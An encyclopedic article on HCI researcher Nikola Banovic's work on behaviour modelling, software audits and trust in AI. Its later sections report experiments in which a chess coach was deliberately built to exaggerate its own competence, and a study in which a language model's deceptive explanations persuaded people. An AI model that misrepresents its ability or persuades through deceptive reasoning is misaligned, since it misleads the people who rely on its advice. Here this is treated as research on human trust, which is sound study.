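# Nikola Banovic: Career and Research in Human-Computer Interaction

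## Education and doctoral research, to 2018

Nikola Banovic is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Michigan. He studies how people without technical training understand artificial intelligence (AI), question it and decide whether to act on its advice.

Banovic works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the design of computer systems for people and the study of how people use them. In his graduate HCI course, students learn to find out what users need, build a working prototype and test it on people. An end user is someone who uses a system but did not build it, and who may have no technical training, such as a nurse reading a risk score on a hospital screen. Explainable AI covers methods that show people how or why an AI system reached an output. The engineer who trained the model behind the risk score might want a list of the measurements that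 raised it, with a number beside each. That list may be useless to the nurse, who has to decide whether to believe the score for one patient. The University of Michigan gives Banovic's specialty as explanations for people like the nurse, "who lack computer science backgrounds". The aim is to improve their AI literacy, the knowledge a person needs to judge what an AI system can and cannot do.

He came to that subject fairly late. Until 2018 he mostly built mathematical models of user behavior, such as how fast people are willing to type, when they leave home, and how hard they brake at an intersection.

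### From Santa Monica to Pittsburgh

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), Banovic earned an associate degree in computer science from Santa Monica College in 2004. At the University of Toronto he earned an honours bachelor's degree in computer science in 2010 and a master's in 2012. He joined the Human-Computer Interaction Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as a graduate researcher in August 2012 and received his doctorate there in 2018. Jennifer Mankoff and Anind Dey co-advised his doctorate, according to make4all's *Nikola Banovic*, a page on the website of Mankoff's research group.

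Banovic also interned at Autodesk Research in Toronto in 2011 and 2012, at Microsoft Research in Redmond in the summer of 2015, and at Uber's Advanced Technologies Center in Pittsburgh in the summer of 2016, as a machine learning intern. In January 2018, he and John Krumm of Microsoft Research published a method for software assistants that have no information about a new user. It picks a few opening questions whose answers best predict the user's other characteristics. They tested it on US census data with 172 variables per person, and the chosen questions improved predictions of variables the software had not asked about.

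### Maps by touch, and the cost of a mistake

Banovic's research at Toronto was about hands and touch screens. Khai Truong, a Toronto professor, co-wrote several of the papers, including a 2012 paper on SpaceSense with Koji Yatani as first author and Banovic as second. SpaceSense was a handheld map for people with visual impairments. Braille maps are expensive, go out of date and may not cover the area a person needs. The team attached vibration motors to different parts of a touch-screen device, so the location of a vibration showed the direction of a destination or bookmarked place. In the user study, participants learned and remembered the layout of places more accurately with the motors than with a version without this spatial feedback, and they attributed the improvement to the feedback.

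A second line of work had a longer life. In 2013 Banovic, Tovi Grossman and George Fitzmaurice, the latter two of Autodesk Research, asked what happens to pointing speed when a missed click costs the user time. Existing models predicted how long it takes to hit a target on a screen and ignored that cost. The three researchers assumed that people try to keep their expected total time low:

expected time = time to move + (chance of a miss × time lost by a miss)

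Moving faster shrinks the first term but raises the chance of a miss. In a made-up example, a quick click takes 0.5 seconds and misses 10% of the time, while a careful one takes 0.7 seconds and misses 2% of the time. If a miss adds one second, the quick click is faster on average, at 0.6 seconds versus 0.72. If a miss adds five seconds, the careful click is faster, at 0.8 seconds versus 1.0. In the experiment, the time penalty for errors significantly changed people's performance, and the model's optimal times predicted the observed times well.

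Banovic applied this idea to phone keyboards during his doctorate. As first author of a 2017 study, he showed with his co-authors that typists slow down when errors have greater consequences, so estimates of top typing speed that ignore this caution are too high. Autocorrect should help by reducing those consequences. *The Limits of Expert Text Entry Speed* (Banovic, Sethapakdi and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that can estimate in seconds how autocorrect of any given accuracy affects typing speed, while a study with real typists takes days. In the model, dislike of errors still limits typing speed when autocorrect is highly accurate, so better correction software alone would not let typists reach their full speed.

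In all of these models the researcher assumes a goal, such as saving time, and works out the behaviour that should follow. For his dissertation, Banovic instead started from recorded behaviour and inferred the preferences that would explain it.

### From phone logs to routines

Banovic's first phone project at Carnegie Mellon was ProactiveTasks (2014), a paper with Christina Brant, Mankoff and Dey on which he was first author. They sorted phone use by length and type into glances, short reviews and longer engagement, then tested a lock screen that offered small tasks suited to a short review. The paper won the best paper award at that year's MobileHCI conference.

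A year later he was third author, behind Karen Church and Denzil Ferreira, of a paper that revisited two earlier phone studies using three sets of usage records. The records differed on the most popular apps and on how long people used their phones. The researchers could not work out why, because the year, the way each team found its participants and the method of study had all varied. The paper received an honorable mention at MobileHCI 2015. It illustrates a problem with behaviour logs, the long files of readings that phones, watches and cars produce. These logs contain almost no information about why people did what they did, despite recording their actions in great detail.

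In his dissertation, *Computational Method for Understanding Complex Human Routine Behaviors*, Banovic (2018) proposed modeling the complex system that produces such a log, as climate scientists do with weather records, and using the model to explore "what-if" questions. He studied only routines, the actions people repeat in particular situations.

The fullest technical account is in *Data Processing System for Generating Data Structures*, a patent application by Dey, Banovic and Mankoff (2018) based on the same research. The researchers first divide the log into pairs, each made up of a situation, for instance Tuesday, 8 a.m., at home since the previous hour, and the action the person took next, such as staying or leaving for work. They then count how often each action in each situation led to each possible next situation, because a person who leaves for work may or may not arrive within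 the hour, depending on traffic. They assume that the next situation depends only on the present situation and action. A model with this structure is called a Markov decision process.

The remaining part is the reward, a number for how much the person gains from doing a given thing in a given situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and a computer searches for the behaviour that collects the most. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses known behaviour to find the rewards. Banovic and his advisers described every situation and action by a list of features (the hour, the place, the pedal position) and defined the reward as a weighted sum of them, so the computer's task was to find the weights.

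Many sets of weights and choice probabilities could fit a log more or less well, so the method needs a principle for picking one. The researchers took it from a Carnegie Mellon thesis, Ziebart (2010), *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The fitted model must show each feature as often, on average, as the log does. Among all the models that pass this test, the algorithm selects the one whose choices are otherwise as spread out as possible, so that it builds in no pattern that the data do not require. The resulting rule for choices is

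P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action *a* in situation *s*, which is the immediate reward plus the expected value of whatever follows. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all available actions, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of an action is thus proportional to the exponential of its value.

Suppose a parent leaving work can drive straight to the school, with value 2, or stop at the gym first, with value 1. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, and their sum is 10.11, so the model gives the school a probability of 73% and the gym 27%. A model that always chose the best option would predict the school every day and treat each gym visit as a mistake. The exponential rule includes the gym as a less common choice, which matters if the aim is to understand how routines vary.

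To find the weights, the computer starts from a guess, calculates the values and choice probabilities, and runs the model forward to calculate how often the simulated person would end up in each situation. It then compares the simulated feature counts with those in the log, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

Years earlier, Dey, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had used this mathematics in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* to infer the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of driving. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* set out the earlier form of the method, also with driving as the test case. Others had used the algorithm to predict what a person would do next. Banovic saw that it could also describe routines, because in making those predictions it computes how often each situation occurs and how likely each action is in that situation,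 which are the two quantities a researcher needs to describe a routine.

### Families and drivers

Banovic made that argument as first author of *Modeling and Understanding Human Routine Behavior* (2016), written with Tofi Buzali, Fanny Chevalier, Mankoff and Dey. The paper received an honorable mention at CHI, the largest conference in HCI. The team reused two sets of records from earlier studies. The figures below come from the patent application by Dey and colleagues.

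The first set contained the location of every member of three two-parent families, recorded once a minute for 149 days in total. The team used it to study who collects the children and what happens when the plan changes. The second set came from people driving their own cars on their usual routes for three weeks, while sensors recorded speed, pedals and steering every half second. The team kept only the 49,690 passages through intersections, where aggressive driving is most likely to appear.

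For each person, the researchers trained the model on nine tenths of the data and tested how well it predicted the next action in the remaining tenth, rotating through all ten parts. They compared it with two simple methods, one that always predicts the most common action overall and one that predicts the most common action in each situation.

| Share of next actions predicted correctly | Family schedules | Driving |
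|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |
| Most common action in each situation | 66% | 58% |
| Most common action overall | 51% | 33% |

The family result is a clear win, though on only three families. On driving, the lookup method was four points better. Dey and colleagues call the two scores similar and suggest that lookup did well because the test data happened to resemble the training data, which won't always be the case. Their explanation is plausible but theoretical. A test within one driver's own trips doesn't show how well either method would work on unfamiliar roads.

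The models were also meant for people to study, so the team drew them as diagrams, with circles for situations, squares for actions and thicker lines for likelier steps, and gave them to researchers who work with behavioural data. Three of these researchers saw that one parent dropped a child off but never picked the child up, and correctly inferred that the other parent did, without seeing that parent's diagram. All of them found that aggressive drivers go through intersections faster, though Dey and colleagues concede that people may have expected this before they looked.

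### Spotting aggressive driving without labelling it

To train a computer to recognise aggressive driving, researchers usually have experts label thousands of short episodes as aggressive or not. This is slow and expensive, and a single episode is often hard to judge. An earlier team trying to predict when parents would forget to pick up a child labelled each case by hand and then checked the labels with the families.

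Banovic and six co-authors avoided this in a 2017 CHI paper, again with him as first author, by labelling drivers instead of individual episodes. If a driver's questionnaire answers and self-reported traffic violations suggested an aggressive style, they counted everything that driver did as aggressive. These "weak" labels take little effort to produce but are wrong in many individual cases. The team added speed limits, road layouts and traffic signs from a public map to the data, then fitted one routine model to the aggressive drivers and another to the rest.

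To classify a new episode, the computer calculates the probability of its exact sequence of situations and actions under each model, then applies Bayes' rule, treating the two models as equally likely at the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that an episode has probability 0.3 under the aggressive model and 0.1 under the other. The probability that it belongs to the aggressive routine is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The computer assigns episodes near 50% to neither group. It can also use the models to generate behaviour, by starting from a situation in which someone drove aggressively and sampling what a calmer driver would probably have done. The team used both methods in a simulator that replayed the real drive beside the calmer alternative.

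Two licensed driving instructors checked the output. They first rated a random set of episodes, and those they called aggressive had a higher median probability under the model (62%) than those they called non-aggressive (48%). The researchers used these ratings to set the cut-off at 55%. In a second round, the instructors agreed that 72.5% of the episodes the system had flagged were aggressive, called 5% non-aggressive, and called the rest neither. They rated 85% of the generated alternatives as non-aggressive.

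This is a respectable result for a system trained without labelled episodes, but the evidence is limited. The only two judges were the ones whose ratings had set the cut-off, and their second round covered only flagged episodes, so it did not measure how much aggressive driving the system missed. The number of drivers is also unclear, because Dey and colleagues give 22 in one place and 26 in another, with the same 542 hours and 1,017 trips both times. Whatever the system's exact accuracy, it seems useful to know that drivers labelled non-aggressive often drove aggressively too. A questionnaire that sorts people into two kinds will therefore overlook many episodes worth correcting.

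Banovic lists another honorable mention at CHI 2017 but does not say which paper earned it. He had two first-author papers there, this one and the first typing study.

### Preferences and reasons

The fitted weights do not necessarily correspond to a person's motives. In the parent's example the values were 2 and 1, but 12 and 11 would produce the same 73% and 27%, because only the difference affects the choice. Over a whole day of linked decisions, quite different sets of rewards can lead to the same behaviour, and further observation will not distinguish them. If one parent leaves work at five every day to see the children and another does so to avoid an argument, their logs may be identical.

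The features also limit what the model can find. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that the driving data contained nothing about other vehicles. If a driver brakes hard because another car cuts in, the log records only the braking, and the algorithm can only attribute it to the driver's preferences. The instructors also could not properly rate some episodes without knowing what else was on the road.

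Banovic and his co-authors describe the link between situations and actions as "causal". In Ziebart's principle, this is a technical term meaning that a choice may depend on what has happened so far, but not on what comes later. That is a sensible condition on a model of behaviour over time, but it is not evidence that a situation caused an action, which would normally take an experiment in which someone changes the situation and observes the result. The distinction hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's commute, but it matters a lot for the dissertation's what-if questions, because an answer about a situation unlike those in the log is only as reliable as the inferred preferences.

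Transport researchers have since used related methods with deep neural networks. Examples include *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Context-aware inverse reinforcement learning for modeling individuals' daily activity schedules* (2025). A neural network can capture preferences that a weighted sum misses, but its weights are much harder to interpret, and several rewards can still fit the same behaviour.

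In one common episode, the driver passed through a set of traffic lights at a steady 35 miles per hour, exactly the speed limit, and Dey and colleagues' system flagged this as probably aggressive. Calmer drivers tended to slow a little on the approach. The researchers claim only that holding a steady speed there is more typical of people who also commit violations, not that the driver was endangering anyone.

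## Behaviour models and software audits at Michigan, from 2018

Banovic was an assistant professor at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2024. He lists a graduate course on computational modeling in HCI as his first there, followed by an undergraduate course on modeling human behaviour. In 2020 Audrey, a chatbot from a Michigan team, reached the semi-finals of Amazon's Alexa Prize. The university describes the team as twelve students, and Banovic co-wrote the technical report on the chatbot.

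Banovic continued to model people's behaviour, now studying patients instead of drivers, and began testing software that makes decisions about people. Both kinds of work require someone to turn a clinician's or lawyer's expert knowledge into something a computer can run.

### Forecasting how the day will end

Multiple sclerosis (MS) is a progressive disease of the central nervous system. Pain and fatigue vary over the day, and clinicians see their patients too rarely to follow the changes. If people with MS knew in the morning that they would probably struggle with stairs by evening, they could spread out their errands and rest between them. Earlier machine-learning models could identify people who were already doing badly but did not forecast when someone would decline.

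Das Antar, Kratz and Banovic (2023) tried to make that forecast in *Behavior Modeling Approach for Forecasting Physical Functioning of People with Multiple Sclerosis*. The first author, Anindya Das Antar, was then Banovic's doctoral student. The team used records that MS clinicians had already collected from 107 adults who could walk. For seven days, each person wore a wrist sensor, rated their pain and fatigue five times a day, and answered questions at bedtime about everyday tasks such as getting out of a car or turning a key. The team sorted the bedtime answers into low, medium and high functioning, separately for the legs and for the arms and hands.

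The model has the same structure as the routine models in Banovic's dissertation. A situation combines fixed facts, such as age and type of MS, with the time of day, current pain and fatigue, and the last reported functioning. An action covers how active the person was, how often they paused, and whether they filled in the next report. The team kept skipped reports as behaviour in the data because people may skip one for a relevant reason, such as feeling ill.

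Inverse reinforcement learning supplies the chance of each action in each situation. For what happens next, the team built a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of the factors that influence one another, with a table of probabilities for each. They drew its arrows from clinical research and the advice of a clinical psychologist on the team. The probability of a whole day is the product of its steps:

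P(day) = P(s₀) × P(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

s₀ is the situation on waking and a₀ is the first action. To make a forecast, the computer simulates 10,000 days, each starting from the person's present situation, and counts how they end. In a hypothetical case where 5,500 days end with medium leg function, 3,000 with low and 1,500 with high, the forecast is "medium".

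The main test used 20 people whose data had not been used to train the model. The researchers compared it with a neural network designed for sequences, using a score that is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. On average, their model scored 10% higher for legs and 13% higher for arms and hands. The advantage grew to 14% and 19% when people's own ratings were available only on waking and the model otherwise relied on sensor data. This second test is closer to ordinary life, because few people would want to rate their pain five times a day.

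Some of the accuracy probably comes from people ending most days much as they ended the day before. In a separate test of one-step-ahead predictions, Das Antar and colleagues removed groups of features one after another. Without the activity data, the score for leg function (F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms) fell from 82% to 78%. Also removing current pain and fatigue made almost no further difference, but then removing the last reported functioning lowered it to 64%. That last report helps least when a day turns out worse than the one before, which is when a warning would be most useful.

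### How much data is enough

The finished model has 30,720 possible situations and more than 800,000 possible pairs of situation and action. The training data covered 79 people for a week each, or 553 days. Most of the pairs cannot have occurred in those records, so the model has to extrapolate to them from recorded pairs with shared features.

Whether 553 days is enough for that is hard to judge by eye. Hossain, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach for Quantifying Data Scarcity when Modeling Human Behavior*, offer a way to calculate it. Tahera Hossain was first author, and Banovic was last, after the Michigan engineer Xun Huan. Their method treats the model's parameters as uncertain and asks how much a dataset of a given size would reduce the uncertainty. The measure is expected information gain, which in its standard form is

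EIG(n) = E[log p(θ | Dₙ) − log p(θ)]

where θ stands for the parameters, Dₙ for a dataset of n days, and E for the average over the datasets that might turn up. The gain is large if the data would rule out most of the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. It rises quickly at first and then flattens, and a researcher can stop collecting where another month of data would add little. Hossain and colleagues tried the method on a model of people with MS.

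Das Antar and colleagues then applied it to their own training set. The 553 days gave 88% of the information they expected from 10,000 days, the most they assumed anyone could collect. This suggests they had enough data to estimate the parameters, but it doesn't show whether the features left out anything important, as the driving data left out other cars.

It is also unclear who would use such a forecast. In 2026, Banovic and three co-authors, including Das Antar and Kratz, published a study of how nine people with MS manage their condition at home. Few of them used health tools made for tracking symptoms. They had put together their own mix of digital and non-digital aids, partly to reduce mental effort and stay positive. The group was small, but people like them would need persuading to use a forecasting tool that requires regular self-ratings.

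In 2024, Patrick Kinnunen, Banovic and nine others used inverse reinforcement learning to study how cancer cells differ from one another.

### Auditing a benefits website

The law determines whether a family qualifies for free school meals, so eligibility is easier to check than a forecast of someone's evening, which can't be checked until the evening comes. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) used this fact to test a government website. Nel Escher, the first author, was Banovic's doctoral student.

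Many US benefits go only to people who can prove that they are poor enough, and the application forms can be dozens of pages long. Pennsylvania therefore offers, alongside its full application, a short online questionnaire called "Do I Qualify?" that predicts whether a household is eligible for five benefits. The prediction is unofficial, so a family wrongly told "no" has no decision to appeal and no paper trail. The family would also have to know the eligibility rules already to notice the mistake.

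An algorithm audit tests a system from outside with chosen inputs. Most earlier audits looked for bias, for instance whether a job-search site ranks men above women, and had no list of correct answers to compare with. Escher and Banovic made one. Their method has four steps:

1. **Generate test households.** They started from census survey records of Pennsylvania households and estimated the few answers that the survey lacked, such as a household's total resources.
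2. **Submit them.** A script filled in the web form for 68,983 households, up to ten at a time, and saved each answer. It paused whenever the website slowed down, to avoid getting in the way of real applicants.
3. **Code the eligibility rules.** A researcher with degrees in both law and computer science went through hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals and wrote a program for each benefit.
4. **Compare the answers.** They counted wrong rejections separately from wrong acceptances, because losing food assistance does more harm than filling in a pointless form.

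An invented household has a mother who earns $38,000 a year, a 17-year-old daughter who is at school and earns $6,000 from a part-time job, and two younger children. Nobody is elderly or disabled. The script enters these details, and the website adds the two incomes to get $44,000. The food assistance limit for a household of four was $41,200, so the website classes the household as ineligible. But the rules exclude the wages of a schoolchild of 17 or younger who lives with a parent, so the coded rules count only the mother's $38,000 and class the household as eligible. The comparison marks the website's result as a wrong rejection.

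Escher and Banovic found this error in a similar test household. When they manually changed a 16-year-old's income from $5,000 to zero, the website's answer changed from "ineligible" to "eligible".

| Benefit | Accepted by the website | Accepted by the coded rules | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidized child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 | Rejected every household |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 | Accepted some rich families, missed some foster children |
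| Food assistance | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 | Counted schoolchildren's wages |
| Cash assistance | 2,266 | No total given | Rejected grandparents raising grandchildren |
| Health coverage | 68,603 | No total given | Sent people over 65 to the wrong program |

The ranges reflect stricter and looser readings of the rules, since the website does not collect all the information that legally affects eligibility. The child care result is the same under every reading. The researchers also entered ten of the rejected families by hand, and the website turned down all ten. It accepted a family of five with an income of $828,500 for free or reduced-price school meals, where the income limit was $55,815.

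Escher and Banovic also write that the website accepted many clearly ineligible wealthy households for food assistance. Their figures contradict this, because every household it accepted for that benefit also passed both versions of the coded rules.

One question on the form seemed to have no purpose. Households inquiring about cash assistance were asked whether each female member between 10 and 60 had undergone an operation that prevents pregnancy. The researchers found no such condition in the cash assistance rules. When they resubmitted 9,074 households with the answer changed from yes to no, none of the results changed.

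The method depends on accurate coded rules, and official sources can be misleading. Pennsylvania's cash assistance manual still described a program that the state had ended in August 2019, the month before the test. The audit also does not establish how many families gave up after being wrongly told they were ineligible. Escher and Banovic say that this needs more study, and that the errors might not matter much if people apply anyway.

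They had asked for the website's source code but did not get it. They report that the state's Department of Human Services did not respond to the errors. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* covered the findings in September 2020.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

Escher and Banovic recommended in 2020 that lawyers and software engineers work together and learn something about each other's field. *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), by Escher, Jeffrey Bilik, Banovic and Ben Green, tested what happens when a lawyer joins a programming team.

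They asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a program that asks people about their debts and predicts whether the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, working alone or in pairs. The other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had professional legal experience. The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, family support payments such as child support, and certain education debts. These education debts can be cancelled if repayment would cause "undue hardship".

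Courts consider each debt separately, and a correct program has to do the same. Only two of the fifteen programs did. Eight of the nine computer-science teams got this wrong, as did five of the six mixed teams. With so few teams, the gap between 89% and 83% is far too small to show whether the law students helped, but adding one did not guarantee a correct program, even where courts agree.

The two kinds of team made errors for different reasons. Many of the computer scientists misread the law. Several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan, and one participant said this "doesn't seem right" but kept to that reading. The law students generally understood the law but struggled to explain it to their partners. Most wrote an outline or drew a flowchart, and these often left out what to do about a person with several debts. One flowchart stopped as soon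 as the user reported a fraud debt, so someone who also had a student loan would get no advice about the loan. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the program.

The law students did make a difference on "undue hardship". All six mixed teams saw that the phrase was ambiguous, and none of the other nine did. Six of those nine simply asked users whether they faced undue hardship, and two borrowed a definition from disability law. But five of the six mixed teams then made the test stricter than judges do, because they thought a computer needed a precise cutoff, and the sixth told users to ask a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced the courts' "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty.

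The participants were students working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to large companies that have refined their products for years. They also did not require formal software tests, although Escher and Banovic had recommended a shared list of test cases in 2020. Three kinds of debt make only eight combinations, so a lawyer could write down the right answer for each and run the finished program on all of them. This might catch errors that a lawyer who only explained the law would miss.

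The one mixed team that got the structure right worked together more closely than the others. The law student read court decisions aloud, asked how the code files fitted together, and wrote the final instructions in a form close to code. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether court clerks could use their program to decide real cases. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, but none of the six law students did. The computer scientist on the team that got the structure right also said no.

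## Experiments on misplaced trust in AI, 2023–2025

A user who did not know bankruptcy law would have had little chance of spotting the errors in the student teams' programs. Between 2023 and 2025, Banovic co-wrote four studies of people in a similar position, who have to decide whether to follow a program's advice.

### Two chess coaches

Definitions of trustworthy AI usually include competence, transparency and fairness. A developer could meet all three standards and still lose users to a worse product that exaggerates its abilities. In *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough* (2023), Banovic (first author), Yang and colleagues tested whether this happens.

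The 120 participants played three games of chess against a computer opponent. Two other chess engines coached them by suggesting moves. One coach was competent and fair, while the other was incompetent and unfair and always exaggerated its competence. The researchers varied how transparent the coaches were about how well they played.

Transparency about how good an adviser is can protect users by helping them decide how far to follow it, but only if the information is true. In an invented example, the good coach finds a strong move 80% of the time and reports 80%, while the bad one manages 40% and reports 90%. A participant who believes both reports will follow the bad coach and get half as many strong moves. Without the reports, the participant would have to judge the moves themselves, which is hard for a weak player but not misleading.

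The researchers measured trust by how often participants made the moves each coach recommended. This measures reliance on the advice, which causes harm when the advice is bad. A questionnaire can miss reliance, because people may say they are sceptical of a program and still do what it recommends.

The participants could not tell how competent the coaches were, and they trusted the untrustworthy one. Banovic and colleagues conclude that such a system can deceive its users, and call for designs that help people assess whether an AI deserves trust. The result is more worrying because the participants had a better coach to compare it with, while people often have only one program to consult.

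Three games also gave participants little to learn from. Each game has one result, which depends on dozens of moves, so a beginner who loses may not know which move was the mistake. People might do better over thirty games, or with a program that showed them after each move how much that move had weakened their position.

### What following a move says about trust

The chess experiment measured whether participants followed advice, which does not always show whether they trusted the adviser. A participant may follow a coach out of curiosity, to save effort, or because they already planned to play the suggested move. Another may trust a coach completely but ignore the advice because they would rather win by themselves. Everett and colleagues separate trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour for this kind of reason in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*.

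A simple count of accepted suggestions is a weak measure even of behaviour, because a bad engine sometimes suggests a good move, and a participant who takes it has made no mistake. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, so measuring it requires counting the bad suggestions separately. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the goal for designers as appropriate reliance rather than getting people to accept as much advice as possible.

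The researchers built the exaggeration into the weak coach, so the experiment tests whether people fall for inflated claims and provides no evidence on whether an AI system would start making them unprompted. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the risks from deceptive AI, cites the experiment in a passage on enfeeblement, the worry that people will hand over more and more decisions to machines and stop challenging them. The experiment fits that worry, but three games of chess are far too short to show anyone becoming enfeebled.

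It is uncertain how much of this carries over to chatbots. The basic problem seems to carry over, since a language model can produce confident, warm prose whether or not it is good at the task, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out. But a chatbot also gives reasons, which a user can check, and answers questions about many subjects, some of which the user knows well. Experience with a system doesn't necessarily help users judge it. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a study of 254 users found that trust in an AI rose after people tried to break it and failed. One failed attempt by an amateur is weak evidence that a system is reliable.

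In a 2025 MIT Media Lab experiment with 589 participants, deceptive explanations from a language model persuaded people more than honest ones, though noticing invalid logic could help users detect the deception. The chess players could not check a coach's claims about its own ability in this way.

### Showing a model's doubt

A tool that predicts loan repayment may give one borrower a 95% chance of repaying and another a 55% chance. If it displays only "will repay" for both, users cannot see the difference.

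Snehal Prabhudesai, one of Banovic's doctoral students, led *Understanding Uncertainty*, a 2023 study of how people respond when they can see a model's uncertainty. Banovic was the last author. The 17 participants were lay decision-makers, people with little background in mathematics who might use a predictive tool for an important decision. They thought aloud while using an interactive visualization, a tool that showed only a model's predictions, and a version of that tool that also showed the model's uncertainty.

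The uncertainty information made participants slow down and think analytically about their decisions. They became more vigilant and relied on the model less in cases where they should not have relied on it. This is a plausible account of how showing a model's uncertainty could work, and think-aloud studies are good for developing such accounts. The study is poorly suited to measuring the size of the effect, because it had only 17 participants and talking through a decision may itself make people more careful. Each participant also used all the tools, so what they learned from one could affect how they used the next.

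People who become so cautious that they doubt every prediction will also reject good ones, and their decisions may not improve. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues tested decisions directly in two online experiments. In the first, people did better when they saw predictions with uncertainty than when they saw predictions alone. Other researchers, however, have found that people agree with a model more when they can see its uncertainty, perhaps because showing uncertainty makes the model seem honest.

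All of this assumes that the model can produce a sensible measure of its own doubt, which for a large neural network takes a lot of computing. Prabhudesai, Banovic and four others worked on that problem in another 2023 paper, about a network that outlines brain tumors on medical scans. Training normally leaves each of a network's weights with one fixed value. A Bayesian method gives the weights a range of plausible values and averages over them:

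P(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) × [P(y | x, w₁) + P(y | x, w₂) + … + P(y | x, w_M)]

Here x is the scan, y is the label for one spot on it (tumor or healthy), D is the training data, and w₁ to w_M are M different sets of plausible weights. If nearly all the versions of the network label a spot as tumor, the result is fairly certain. If they split evenly, a doctor should look again. Varying all 7.8 million of the network's weights would take too much computation, so the team varied the weights in only one layer, which they picked by analyzing how sensitive the network was to changes in each layer.

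### A biased model in the hospital

The chess players and the 17 lay decision-makers may have gone wrong because they lacked expertise, but clinicians have years of training in the decisions that medical AI is meant to support. Sarah Jabbour, a Michigan researcher, led a randomized study of clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. Banovic was sixth of its eight authors.

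The participants, from 13 US states, were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Each received written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe properly. Each case included symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

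Clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. A biased model repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. For instance, it might predict pneumonia in every very old patient. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive only the predictions. The explanations were image-based, a common type that typically highlights the parts of an X-ray that most affected the model's score.

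The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Source of the predictions | Predictions alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The loss from a biased model was about four times the gain from a standard one. That allows a rough calculation. If a share b of a hospital's cases received biased predictions and the rest received standard ones, without explanations, the gains and losses would cancel when

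2.9 × (1 − b) = 11.3 × b

which gives b ≈ 0.20. On these figures, a tool that was biased for more than about one patient in five would leave clinicians less accurate than having no tool. The real threshold could be quite different, since both estimates are uncertain and bias in a real model may be milder or worse than in the trial.

Regulators had recommended explanations as a way to limit the harm from model errors. With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect or slightly reduced it. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3-point loss. This is strong evidence against relying on that type of explanation. It is weaker evidence about other types, such as one that told the clinician that the model was relying on the patient's age.

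### Withholding the wrong predictions

If clinicians cannot ignore a bad prediction, the designer could avoid showing it to them. In this approach, called selective prediction, the software hides predictions that are likely to do harm and leaves the person to decide alone. Researchers had mostly evaluated it by simulation, assuming that people would be as accurate when the software withheld a prediction as they were when working without AI.

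*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine states. Automation bias means over-reliance on a machine. Banovic was third of the seven authors. The cases again involved respiratory failure and came from 45 real patients. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses. Each diagnosis had one standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

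Every clinician handled three cases alone and then six with AI. In three of those six, the model was badly wrong about at least one of the three conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the badly wrong predictions but still saw the rest. For example, a patient might have a high score for heart failure, a low score for COPD and no score for pneumonia.

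These are the results for the conditions the model tended to get wrong:

| Treatment decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell 12 points when they saw the bad predictions, much as in the earlier trial. Withholding those predictions restored 5 points, and the remaining gap to the baseline was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment fell almost exactly to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed about as high as when clinicians saw the bad predictions, and significantly higher than when they worked alone. Diagnoses followed a similar pattern. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the more harmful error in these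 patients.

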